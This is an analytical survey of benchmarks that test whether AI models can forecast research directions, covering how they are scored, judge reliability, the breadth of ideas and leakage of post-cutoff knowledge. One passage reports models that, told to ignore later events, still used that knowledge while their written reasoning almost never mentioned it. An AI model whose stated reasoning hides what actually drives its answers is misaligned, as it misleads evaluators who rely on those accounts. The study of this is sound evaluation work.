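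Li and colleagues score five ranked ideas in each of their 624 forecasting rounds, which they call episodes. For each idea, an embedding search retrieves the ten closest papers from the outcome window. The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the idea with each paper's title and abstract and gives three scores, each from 0 to 3. The problem score measures whether the paper addresses the same core problem, and the method score measures whether it uses a similar approach. The specificity score measures how much of what is distinctive about the idea appears in the paper.

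A paper matches if its problem and method scores add up to at least 5 and its specificity score is at least 2. One of the first two scores must therefore be a 3 and the other at least a 2, so a shared topic isn't enough.

A later paper can match an idea without containing all of it. The judge's instructions include an example about reducing the memory that a language model needs for long texts. The idea was to train a predictor of which stored items matter and to keep them at different levels of numerical precision. The paper discarded the less important items but had no trained predictor and no mixed precision. The instructions give it scores of 3, 2 and 2, which makes it a match.

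A single point can decide whether the judge accepts a paper as a match. In an earlier version of the test, one idea was to search automatically for multi-turn jailbreaks (conversations that get a model to break its safety rules) using "tactic planning". The judge accepted a paper whose program chose among seven known attacks. It rejected a second paper, whose program discovered its own strategies, after giving it the same scores for problem and method but a 1 for specificity. The second program was not obviously further from the idea than the first.

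The following invented episode shows how judgments become a score. The three numbers are the problem, method and specificity scores. The table omits retrieved papers that were far from matching.

| Idea | Closest papers and their scores | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper A: 3, 1, 2 | None, because 3 + 1 is below 5 |
| 2 | Paper B: 3, 2, 2 | Yes, from paper B |
| 3 | Paper B: 3, 3, 2; paper C: 2, 3, 2 | Yes, from paper C, because idea 2 has used paper B |
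| 4 | Paper B: 2, 3, 3 | None, because idea 2 has used paper B |
| 5 | Paper D: 3, 3, 1 | None, because specificity is below 2 |

Hit@5 is 1 if at least one of the five ideas earns credit and 0 otherwise. Precision@5 is the fraction of the five ideas that earn credit. This episode has a Hit@5 of 1 and a Precision@5 of 2/5, or 0.4. Li and colleagues average both measures over all episodes.

Each paper can count toward only one idea per episode, so a model can't score five times by rewording the same idea. HindSight has no such limit, so a single paper can raise the scores of many ideas.

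Hit@5 is a lenient measure. Five ideas with ten papers each make 50 comparisons, and a single pass makes the episode a hit. If a judge wrongly passed just 3% of pairs, and its errors were independent, about 78% of episodes would count as hits even if no idea matched any paper. Precision@5 is less vulnerable to these errors because one wrong pass adds only 0.2 to the episode's score.

### Broad ideas match more papers

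Li and colleagues tested several ways of giving a model the earlier literature. The most successful was to have it condense up to 60 recent papers into one paragraph and forecast from that paragraph alone. With this method, GPT-4.1 reached a Hit@5 of 0.756, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reached 0.949. Qwen2.5-7B also had the higher Precision@5, 0.528 against 0.297, so its lead wasn't due to Hit@5 being lenient.

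It would be surprising if the smaller model had better foresight, so Li and colleagues checked whether it was writing broader ideas. They sampled 832 ideas from GPT-4.1, two Qwen2.5 models and their own forecasting system. GPT-4.1-mini rated each idea without seeing later papers or being told which model wrote it. It gave 0 to 3 points each for how specific the problem, method and setting were, and for whether the idea could be tested. Breadth is 12 minus the total, so a higher number means a broader idea. When the models forecast from the summary paragraph, GPT-4.1's ideas had an average breadth of 3.58 and Qwen2.5-7B's averaged 6.58.

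Broader ideas matched more often. Li and colleagues sorted the 832 ideas into four groups by breadth. Later papers matched 20.5% of the ideas in the narrowest group, 22.9% and 34.7% in the next two, and 40.6% in the broadest. Qwen2.5-7B also averaged more matches per idea, at 1.47 of the ten retrieved papers, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4.1.

The same problem affects the comparison between ways of presenting the literature. The table below puts Li and colleagues' breadth ratings beside their Hit@5 scores. It leaves out a fifth method, which often produced fewer than five ideas.

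| What the model forecast from | GPT-4.1: breadth | GPT-4.1: Hit@5 | Qwen2.5-7B: breadth | Qwen2.5-7B: Hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent abstracts | 1.08 | 0.487 | 3.87 | 0.571 |
| Abstracts selected for relevance | 1.87 | 0.696 | 5.04 | 0.769 |
| Notes on older papers, plus recent abstracts | 2.50 | 0.729 | 5.60 | 0.869 |
| One summary paragraph | 3.58 | 0.756 | 6.58 | 0.949 |

For both models, each row of the table has broader ideas and a higher score than the row above it. A summary may help a model predict where a field is heading, or it may just remove the details that would have made the model's ideas specific enough to fail.

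Breadth can't fully explain the scores. GPT-4.1 forecasting from a summary and Qwen2.5-7B forecasting from recent abstracts wrote ideas of similar breadth (3.58 and 3.87), but GPT-4.1 scored much higher, 0.756 against 0.571. The two models worked from different material, though, which may also have affected their scores. Li and colleagues' own forecasting system wrote the broadest ideas, at 7.98, but scored only 0.545. The ideas it sent to the judge typically described the approach in four words, so there may have been too little in them to match.

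Li and colleagues say they can't tell how much of Qwen2.5's lead comes from breadth and how much from foresight. The natural check would be to compare ideas of equal breadth from the two models, but the models' breadth ratings barely overlap, so there are few such ideas and results based on them would be unstable. The link between breadth and matching could also partly reflect differences between topics or between methods of presenting the literature.

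A stricter rule that requires a specificity score of 3 shrank Qwen2.5-7B's lead in Hit@5 only from 0.192 to 0.163. Breadth could still explain the lead, because the specificity score measures how fully a paper carries out an idea, and a paper can fully carry out a broad idea. For example, "Use retrieved documents to reduce errors in medical answers" is broad, but many papers do exactly that and could earn a 3.

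Li and colleagues suggest a more conclusive experiment, in which a tester would write a broad and a narrow version of the same idea, have someone confirm that the core content is the same, and score both against the same papers. Any difference in match rate would then come from the wording.

HindSight seems to have the opposite problem, since Jiang found that grand but vague ideas tended to match nothing. This is probably because a judge checks whether a paper is an instance of the idea, and a vague idea has many instances, whereas an embedding with a threshold measures how similar the two texts are, and a text with few technical terms isn't much like an abstract full of them. If so, changing the scoring method could reverse which of two systems looks better, even with the same ideas.

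One partial remedy is to score the parts of an idea separately, as Zhong and colleagues do. They give more weight to the parts that papers rarely share, because even papers by human researchers match one another on the problem far more often than on the approach.

### Do people agree on what counts as a match?

A judged match is only as reliable as the judge, and researchers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Li and colleagues had eight people label 340 pairs of ideas and papers without seeing the judge's verdicts. At least two people labelled each of 30 core pairs, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa = 0.135). If people can't agree on whether a paper took up an idea, their labels aren't a firm standard for checking the judge.

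This figure is uncertain because the sample was only thirty pairs. The pairs also came from an earlier experiment with a different judge, so the figure doesn't measure the current judge's accuracy. The eight people were authors of the study and members of their research group. They worked from brief instructions, whereas the judge had a description of every score and worked examples. With the same guidance, they might have agreed more.

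In an earlier check, one expert labelled 80 pairs, reconsidered the disagreements after reading the judge's reasons, and ended up accepting 36 of the judge's 40 matches (90%). In the blind study, people confirmed only 46% of the judge's matches. The two samples differ, but the drop suggests that reading the judge's reasons had drawn the expert towards its verdicts. The blind study also estimated that the judge had found only about 4% of the pairs that people would have called matches, so an inaccurate judge can make a system look worse as well as better.

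Comparing two language-model judges is cheaper but less informative. The two judges that Li and colleagues used gave the same verdict on 95% of pairs when scoring GPT-4.1's forecasts from summaries. But agreement is easy because most pairs are obvious non-matches, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.54.

Judges can also differ sharply in how readily they give top marks. Under the normal rule, one judge gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, a Hit@5 of 0.532, and the other gave it 0.498. When Li and colleagues required a specificity score of 3, the first judge's figure fell to 0.050 and the second's to 0.191, so the second judge found almost four times as many successful episodes in the same ideas.

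## What changes when the system picks from a list of directions?

When the tester supplies the candidate directions, nobody has to judge whether a later paper took up a freely worded idea. The tester still has to establish which direction the field took, but only once for each list, and can then score every system against the same answer key. Vague wording can't raise a system's score. If one option in four is right, random guessing scores 25% on average.

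Writing the list becomes the hard part. The tester can take the right option from what happened, but she has to find or invent the wrong ones. If she writes all the options knowing the outcome, the right one may be more exact than the others or contain a term that only became common later, and a system could spot it by its wording. Even without these clues, some wrong options are much easier to reject than others.

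### How the wrong options move the score

In another version of the invented test on sleep and memory, again with a cutoff at the end of 2015, the tester writes 100 items. Each lists four directions, only one of which researchers took up by 2020. Her program can't predict which one they will take up, but it can recognise some directions that are off the subject or that researchers had already settled. It rules those out and guesses among the rest.

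She first draws the wrong options at random from neuroscience reviews of any year, and the program can cross out 80% of them. In 51% of items (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) it crosses out all three and only the right answer is left. In another 38% one wrong option survives and the program has an even chance. Its expected score is

0.512 × 1 + 0.384 × 1/2 + 0.096 × 1/3 + 0.008 × 1/4 = 0.738

She then replaces the wrong options with close rivals, taken from the open questions about sleep and memory in reviews published in 2015. The program can now cross out only 20% of them, and the same calculation gives a score of 31%. Guessing would do at least that well on 100 items about one time in ten. The program and the 25% random floor are the same in both tests, so whether the program looks skilled or clueless depends on the wrong options in the list.

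Close rivals are the better test, but they make the answer key harder to write. Researchers may have taken up one of the rivals too, and the tester would then mark a good pick as wrong. She therefore has to check every option against the later record, including those she meant to be wrong.

### Directions taken from the older literature

Building the options from papers that existed at the cutoff helps protect against hindsight. Tian and colleagues do this in ForeSci, a set of 500 tasks about four areas of AI research: agents, fine-tuning, document retrieval, and image and video generation. A program goes through the earlier papers in date order, sorts them into a tree of topics, and adds branches where papers accumulate. For example, a branch on benchmarks for agents' use of tools divides into branches for different kinds of tools. A candidate direction is one branch or a few related ones.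 It must be supported by enough earlier papers and be specific enough to evaluate. A language model drafts each task, and people check it against the papers.

Hindsight can still affect which tasks survive, because Tian and colleagues revise a task when the later evidence doesn't fit the question.

Of the 500 tasks, 306 have a cutoff of 30 September 2025 and look six months ahead, and 69 have a cutoff of 31 December 2025 and look three months ahead. Many papers that appeared in those windows were probably under way at the cutoff, so a forecaster may only need to notice what people are already working on. These 375 tasks are split equally among picking the direction most likely to gain momentum, naming the main bottleneck in a subfield, and ranking options for a research team. The remaining 125 involve choosing a suitable conference for a project, not a research question.

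Tian and colleagues tried four language models in five setups. Each model answered from memory alone, then with a search tool over the earlier papers, and then inside three research agents that gather evidence and reason about it in several steps. No setup had web access.

The direction task still has the matching problem. The system answers with a written forecast rather than a letter, and a program uses embeddings to measure how close the forecast's claims are to statements about what happened. The program also accepts an average of 4.4 neighbouring directions per task. On this alignment score, which runs from 0 to 1, all 20 combinations of model and setup fell between 0.581 and 0.637.

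The score does not always separate accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones. Tian and colleagues describe two answers from agents running GPT-5.2 that both scored 0.638. One forecast more work on replayable tests of agents' tool use, and a judge found all its claims correct. The other forecast a standard way of evaluating methods that retrain only a small part of a model. The reference answer was a new variety of those methods, and the judge gave the forecast zero for factual accuracy. None of the five setups picks a direction at random, so the scores also lack a random baseline for comparison.

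We can calculate the average score of a random order in the ranking task from the scoring rule. The score is the average of three parts: whether the top option is right, the share of options in the right place (with half credit for a wrong place), and the share of pairs in the right order. With five options, a random order averages 0.20, 0.60 and 0.50 on the three parts, or 0.43 overall. With three options, it averages 0.50 overall. The models scored from 0.449 to 0.687, and the lowest score, from GLM-4.6 working from memory, is about what a random order would get.

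The models did better at picking the top option alone. Depending on the setup, they got it right in 41% to 53% of ranking tasks, compared with 20% for a random pick from five options and 33% from three. However, Tian and colleagues based the reference order on both what later papers did and notes from before the cutoff on feasibility and risk, so a system can also score by agreeing with their judgment.

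Access to the earlier papers hardly helped with picking directions. For each model, the three agents' average alignment was within 0.01 of the model's score from memory. Over all the tasks, the agents gained 0.022 in alignment. They gained more, 0.050, in how persuasive a reviewer would find their answers, as estimated by a program trained on three researchers' ratings. Across 10,000 answers, the correlation between persuasiveness and alignment was only 0.089, so a funder who chose between these forecasts by their persuasiveness would learn very little about which were right.

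### Matching the authors' recommendation

Trehan and Chopra pair the direction a paper's authors recommended with a wrong option, which they call a distractor. They look for distractors among the suggestions for future work in the five most similar papers. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrites all the suggestions in one style. It also checks that each distractor is a plausible next step and differs from everything the authors recommended. The two options must be similar in length. One project, for example, had trained agents to search biomedical papers. Its authors recommended giving the agents tools that scientists use, such as one for following citations, and the distractor was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

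Eight models each judged 80 such pairs in both orders. Llama 4 Maverick chose the authors' direction both times on 45.0% of pairs, the lowest share, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 67.5%, the highest. Models chose the distractor both times on 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs, and their choice changed with the order on the remaining 12.5% to 28.7%.

All eight models score well above the 25% expected from random answers, but that baseline is low because a coin toss often gives different answers to the same pair. An arbitrary but consistent rule, such as always picking the alphabetically first option, would agree with the authors about 50% of the time. A fairer comparison uses only the pairs that a model answered consistently, where chance is 50%. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the authors on 54 of these pairs and disagreed on 12, which is a clear preference. Llama 4 Maverick's split was 36 to 28, and coin tosses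 would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

A program that always picked the direction whose embedding is closer to the project description would score 80%, higher than every model's score. The authors' direction is the closer one in 64 of the 80 pairs, probably because they were writing about their own project and the distractor's authors were writing about another. Trehan and Chopra mention this rule to show that models weren't relying on similarity, and their data support that. In the 169 cases where a model consistently chose the distractor, the authors' option was closer 76.9% of the time, almost the same as the 80% among all pairs. But a future model could score well on this list by using similarity, without any judgment about research. Testers can run a rule like this on any list before they use it, and replace the distractors if the rule scores well.

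The order of the options can strongly affect which one the model picks. In a pilot with three options, Qwen3 Max Thinking agreed with the authors on 25.7% of questions when their direction came first and on 68.6% when it came last. A tester who showed each list once, with the authors' direction usually in the same place, would mostly have measured the model's tendency to pick late options.

The models' consistent disagreements with authors are harder to attribute to how the choice was presented. When Trehan and Chopra reworded the instructions in three ways, models kept between 66.9% and 80.5% of these disagreements. Seven of the models also got a version that asked which direction the researchers would choose, and even then they kept 72.6%. People often disagree with authors too. In a small pilot, ten participants chose the authors' direction in 61.1% of 95 answers, where chance is 50% because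 each person saw a pair in only one order.

An author's recommendation is a good record of what someone close to the work thought was worth doing, but it doesn't show whether the direction proved fruitful. The papers date from December 2025 to February 2026, and the recommendations were published before anyone had tried them. Authors may suggest work they don't intend to do, or mention a weakness because a reviewer insisted on it. They may also know things the summary leaves out, such as which data they already have. The distractor could also be the better idea, which is why Trehan and Chopra report "alignment" and not accuracy. In a few years, someone could turn their pairs into a backtest by checking which direction in each pair researchers had followed and what came of it.

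### Recognising an approach and predicting a result

A model may be good at picking the approach that worked from a list and still be unable to predict what will happen. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities separately in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. Their benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 results published between January 2024 and March 2026. The natural science results come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI results come from public leaderboards and lists of popular papers.

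The language model GPT-4o turned each abstract into up to four types of task. In the multiple-choice task, the system reads a problem and picks which of four approaches will solve it by a given date. In the yes-or-no task, it says whether a particular result will appear by then. In the other two, it proposes an approach in its own words or predicts when the result will be published. GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it wrote the wrong options, so a second model checked that they were plausible and that the abstract didn't support them. People who reviewed a sample agreed with the second model on 85.8% of the multiple-choice questions it had kept, which suggests that about one in seven is flawed.

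The percentages in the table are for results published after each model's training cutoff. The last column is a judge's score, from 0 to 10, for how close the model's own proposal came to the method in the paper.

| Model | Picks the approach from four | Says whether the result will appear | Own proposal matches the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 52.6% | 2.3 |
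| DeepSeek R1 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 51.9% | 2.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.6% | 52.6% | 2.1 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 43.4% | 45.3% | 2.2 |
| Chance | 25% | 50% | not applicable |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models recognise plausible mechanisms but can't forecast which advances will occur. The first column shows that newer models are much better at picking the approach, but part of this skill is probably elimination, as in the sleep example. One question was how to make opioid drugs relieve pain without suppressing breathing. GPT-5.4 rejected two of the wrong options because earlier studies had found little support for them, then chose wrongly between the other two. Knowing which approaches have already had disappointing results is useful to a researcher, but it isn't the same as forecasting which will succeed.

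The last column is better evidence that recognition and foresight differ. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the judge's score for how specific the proposals were rose from 2.9 to 6.2, but the score for matching the paper's method rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. (A low match doesn't make a proposal bad, since there may be several ways to solve the problem.)

The yes-or-no column is hard to interpret. About 43% of these questions describe a real result, and the rest describe a result that GPT-4o altered so that the abstract no longer supported it. Any specific finding is unlikely to appear by a given date, so a sensible forecaster with no inside knowledge would say no to nearly everything. That forecaster would score about 50%, because the score averages the accuracy on real results and on altered ones. Wu and colleagues note that always answering no would get 57%, more than any of the models, but that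 figure is the share of questions that were altered and isn't comparable with the averaged scores in the table.

Some of the "no" labels are doubtful too. One abstract reports that in certain catalysts, interactions between metal atoms outweigh the effect of the oxide underneath them. GPT-4o added the condition that the particles be smaller than two nanometres. The key labels the claim "no" because the abstract doesn't mention this size, but the claim could still be true.

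When Wu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search the web without restriction for a sample of 500 events, it got 95.6% on multiple choice but 59.9% on the yes-or-no questions. They describe some of its mistakes as overlooked conditions or unjustified guesses. Still, if a model gets 60% when it can look up the answer, we can't infer much about its foresight from a score near 50% when it can't. The labels can't be worthless, because people got 73.0% on questions about 100 AI events, while GPT-4o got 52.5% with the same evidence. The participants were told to skip anything they recognised, though some may have remembered more than they realised.

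Multiple-choice accuracy also varied by field. Averaged over the six models, it was about 65% in environmental science, 64% in biology, 53% in AI and 48% in chemistry. The gap between fields depended on the model. GPT-5.4 scored 82% in both chemistry and biology, whereas LLaMA 3.3 scored 33% in chemistry and 52% in biology. GPT-4o may also have written more convincing wrong options in some fields than in others. Chemistry is therefore not necessarily less predictable than the other fields. Accuracy on the yes-or-no questions stayed near chance in every field, from 46.4% in materials science to 51.6% in medicine.

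Publication dates were easier to predict in AI than elsewhere. On a scale where 1 means the exact month, the models averaged 0.48 for AI and between 0.20 and 0.29 for biology, chemistry, physics and medicine. All six models tended to guess too late, with median errors of 4 to 26 months.

None of these tasks quite tests the choice of a question. In the multiple-choice task, the system gets a problem and picks the solution, and in the yes-or-no task, it sees one result at a time. A closer test would list several problems that were open at the cutoff and have the system pick the one on which researchers would make the most progress.

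### The choice of a question or a paper's reception?

Some related benchmarks ask models to predict both what researchers will work on and how others will receive the work. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has models predict citations, awards from peer reviewers, the research directions of faculty members, and the best scores systems will reach on benchmarks. Citations and awards concern papers that already exist, so somebody has already chosen the question. A model could predict them from the quality of the writing or the popularity of the topic. The benchmark scores concern the pace of progress on a goal somebody has already set.

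Only the task about faculty members is directly about choosing what to study, but its correct answer is what a particular person did next, which may depend on a grant, a new student or nearby equipment. A model that knows the person's past work could do well by predicting similar work.

PreScience, by Ajith and colleagues, also concerns the content of research rather than its reception. Models write a future paper's abstract from the earlier papers that most influenced it. But choosing which few papers to build on, out of the thousands available, is a large part of choosing a question, and here the real authors have already made that choice.

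## How can a model be kept from using what it has read about the future?

A good choice in a backtest is evidence of foresight only if the system wasn't trained on text that reveals how things turned out. Researchers could rebuild word embeddings and concept networks for each cutoff date, using only papers published before it. Few testers can afford to train a large language model for each cutoff, so most use one that a company has already trained, on text they usually can't inspect.

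### How later knowledge gets in

Later knowledge reaches a model most directly through its training data. If a test has a 2022 cutoff, a model trained on text up to 2025 may have read the papers used to score the test. Even if it doesn't remember them in detail, a model that has picked up that AI agents became a huge topic will lean towards questions about agents, and many of those will match later papers. Developers can also add later knowledge after training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly stated that Donald Trump took office in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

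A search tool can return later knowledge even when the tester limits it to old pages, because website owners edit pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to pages from January through September of that year. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the prize. The ranking of results can also reveal later knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Similarly, a modern search engine may rank an obscure 2014 paper near the top because of what it later led to.

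Databases also describe old papers with new information. The entry for a paper from 2015 normally shows the citations it has gathered up to today. A system that sees this number, or a search tool that sorts by it, can pick out the lines of work that later flourished, even without access to any later papers. The tester has to hide such counts or recalculate them from papers that existed at the cutoff. Financial databases have a similar problem. In 2002 Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and according to Paleka and colleagues many databases no longer show the original figures.

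The people who prepare a test also know the outcome, and that knowledge can influence which topics they choose. For HindSight, Jiang required each topic to have at least 100 papers in the later record, a condition nobody could have applied in June 2023. It excludes topics that researchers abandoned, so ideas on the remaining topics have more later papers to match. Both of Jiang's systems got the same topics, so this probably inflates both scores rather than favouring one.

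The wording of a question can also reflect hindsight. Wu and colleagues tried to prevent this in CUSP by removing newly coined acronyms and method names. Paleka and colleagues examined sets of forecasting questions that researchers had written from news reports, and on one set even simple classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no answers right. One question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

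Even a fairly worded question can reveal its answer if the system can infer that it is being backtested. Paleka and colleagues imagine a tester in 2025 who reuses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known in 2025, it must be "no".

### HindSight's dates

To prevent leaks, a model's training data should end by the test's cutoff, because the model may have read about anything that happened before its training data ends. HindSight's cutoff is June 2023, but the training data of its model, Llama-3.3-70B, runs to December 2023. The model may therefore have read about six months of the thirty-month outcome window, or a fifth of it. Jiang calls these six months a margin and states the rule backwards, saying that the training cutoff should fall after the test's cutoff to prevent leaks.

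The showcase match falls in those six months. *IP-Adapter*, the much-cited paper that matched an idea for an add-on module for image generators, appeared in August 2023. Llama's training data could have included the paper and about four months of other people's writing about it, so the model may have reproduced what it had read. But the paper presents its module as an improvement on earlier methods, and a model that knew only those might have proposed something similar. The test can't distinguish the two cases, so the match isn't good evidence of foresight.

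Jiang also describes a match between an idea for generating images with less computation and a paper on "self-cascade" models. The paper is probably *Make a Cheap Scaling* (2024), which appeared in February 2024, two months after the model's stated training cutoff. Its content could still be in the training data, because the December 2023 cutoff in the documentation, Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, applies only to pretraining, the main stage of training on general text. Meta then fine-tuned the model on public instruction datasets and more than 25 million synthetic examples, for which the documentation gives no date. Meta released the model on 6 December 2024, so the fine-tuning data could be almost a year newer than the pretraining data.

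A correct margin would start the outcome window after training ended. The strict version starts it at the model's release, because the training data can't include papers that appeared after the developer finished the model. For Llama-3.3-70B that means 6 December 2024, which leaves only about a year of Jiang's record. A looser version starts the window a few months after the stated training cutoff, in spring 2024. Alternatively, Jiang could have kept the study's June 2023 cutoff and used a weaker model already available by then.

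Jiang could also rescore the existing ideas against only the papers from December 2024 onward, to see how much of the retrieval system's 2.5-fold lead remains. The ideas would still come from a model trained on text from after June 2023, but they would get no credit for resembling papers it might have seen. The overlap may not explain any of the lead, since both systems used the same model. It could still have helped the retrieval system more, because that system started each idea from a particular paper, which is a better cue for recalling later work than a topic name.

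### When does a model's knowledge end?

A margin is useful only if the tester knows when training ended, and the cutoff date a developer publishes is a weak guide to that. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish it to warn users when answers may be outdated, not to help anyone separate training data from test data. The published date may also cover only pretraining.

A model's own account of what it knows isn't reliable either. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, initially answered that it had no record of a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October.

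Researchers therefore try to measure a model's effective cutoff, the point at which its knowledge actually runs out. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *FinCutBench* with 200 multiple-choice questions for each month, all about financial facts that became public that month. The model answered without a search tool. They plotted its accuracy by month and fitted a line that starts level, slopes down and then levels off again. The measured cutoff is the month when the line reaches its lower level.

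| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

Sol's accuracy didn't reach its low level until about four months after the stated cutoff, so a tester who relied on the stated date would have started the window too early. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the two dates in the table agree, but that date, February, is only when the model's knowledge stops being reliable. Anthropic gives July 2025 as the cutoff for the training data as a whole.

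The measured date isn't a guarantee either, because a model's training data can still include individual facts from later months. The measured date also varies by subject. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it was March 2026 for market prices, June for industry news and August for economic policy. A date based on financial questions may be wrong for papers on protein folding.

Another method, described in *Lüshi-1840* (2026), uses Wikipedia's edit history. The tester measures how well a model predicts each monthly version of an article, and the version it predicts best suggests how recent the model's copy was. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that research of this kind has found that the effective cutoff can differ between topics and between sources of text. A model may therefore have no single cutoff date, which is a good reason to use the release date whenever the record is long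 enough.

### Frozen libraries and filtered searches

The safest way to let a system look things up is to give it a collection of documents that nobody has updated since the cutoff. *Backtesting with LLMs* describes how FutureSearch, a forecasting company, does this. On the day the company writes a forecasting question, its programs save 10,000 to 20,000 web pages about the subject. Systems tested on that question later can search only those pages. The company's first set of about 150 questions needed roughly 1.5 million pages.

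Someone has to save the pages at the time, so a tester who wants a 2015 cutoff can't start saving them now. Research papers are easier because preprint servers keep the original versions with their dates. The tester can search them with a simple program that counts shared words, which contains no knowledge from after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues warn that such a search may find much less of what the system needs.

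Ma and colleagues kept the live web but filtered the search results twice. Their search tool returns only pages dated before the cutoff, and a second program then removes any result in which it finds information from after the cutoff. The second program is not given the question or its answer, so it can't steer the forecast. In an audit, 1.37% of the results that passed both filters contained later information.

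A system in the test can run four searches with five results each. If each result independently had a 1.37% chance of being a leak, a system that used all its searches would get at least one leaked result about 24% of the time (1 − 0.9863²⁰). Many leaks wouldn't reveal the answer, and they may cluster in a few questions, so the share of spoiled forecasts is probably much lower. Filtering can also remove an old article because somebody updated it. The system then loses the original text, which may have pointed to the wrong answer.

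### Telling a model to forget

Freezing the library doesn't remove what the model already knows. The simplest response is to tell the model to ignore everything after the cutoff. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works by giving nine models yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, on politics, business, technology and other subjects. About 200 of the questions were resolved before any model's training ended, and about 275 were resolved after every model's training had ended. The models answered with probabilities, which were graded by Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25.

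The models did better on the older questions. Li, Wang and colleagues then told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction had worked fully, and the two groups of questions were equally hard, the performance gap would have disappeared, but it shrank by only 48%.

Later questions might be harder, so another test compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training had ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 did slightly better (0.21 against DeepSeek's 0.23), so DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions probably came from having read what happened.

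Having the models reason in writing made little difference once they had the instruction. About 98% of the written reasoning didn't mention later events, yet the forecasts still benefited from knowledge of them. The models trained specifically to reason mentioned later events slightly less often but had a larger remaining gap. A tester therefore can't establish that a system was ignorant of the outcome just because its explanation doesn't mention later papers.

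The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because a model's training data mentions an election thousands of times. Most research papers get little coverage, so they may be more like the business questions. Famous papers are the exception, and they earn the most credit in a test scored by citations.

### Probing for remembered papers

A tester can check whether a model remembers a paper instead of trying to suppress the memory. Asking the model if it recognises the paper is unreliable, because it may answer yes even for a paper written after its training ended. Asking it to name the authors from the title is better, but it can easily guess a common surname or a team that has published on the subject before. A stronger test is to give the model the title and ask for details of the findings, or to blank out key words in the abstract and ask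 the model to fill them in.

Each of these probes needs a baseline, because a well-informed model can guess a lot about a paper from its title alone. A model released before the paper appeared shows how much can be guessed. If a newer model gets many more details right, it has probably read the paper, although some of the difference may come from better guessing.

The tester can then drop the papers that a model seems to remember. Failing a probe is weaker evidence of ignorance than passing one is of memory, since a model may recall something only when given the right prompt, as may have happened with GPT-4o and the meeting. Probes also test for memory of particular papers, but a system choosing questions can benefit just as much from a general sense of which topics later became popular.

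### Models trained only on old text

The most thorough defence is a model that has never read anything from after the cutoff. Finance researchers began building such models to test market predictions. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which adds Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists several of them. TiMaGPT (2024) is a set of twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. ChronoGPT (2025) has yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. These would suit a backtest of question choice well, since a tester could use a 2015 version for a 2015 cutoff and check its choices against ten years of outcomes.

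Other projects use much earlier cutoffs. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained only on text from before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training). *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which is about half that size and was trained on text up to 1913. Ranke-4B (2025), also listed in *Wieszcz-XIX*, has versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

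Even these models can be trained on later text, because old books come in new editions with modern introductions and libraries get dates wrong. The standard version of GPT-1900 contains some text from after 1900, according to the description of a stricter version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Luo and colleagues filtered their texts extensively and wrote a test of 2,344 historical events to measure the model's knowledge of the world before 1913 and detect any knowledge of what came later. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising short descriptions of events were to their model. They report that surprise rises after the cutoff, most of all for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off (quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*).

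A tester could give such a model, trained on text up to 1911, the physics of the day and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The training plan for GPT-1900 ends with a stage called "discovery RL" (reinforcement learning, or training by reward). But a test on one famous discovery has the same weakness as the early tests on fish oil, because it has a single answer that the tester already knows. A test of choice would have to make the model pick from the many problems that physicists were considering in 1911, most of which did not prove fruitful.

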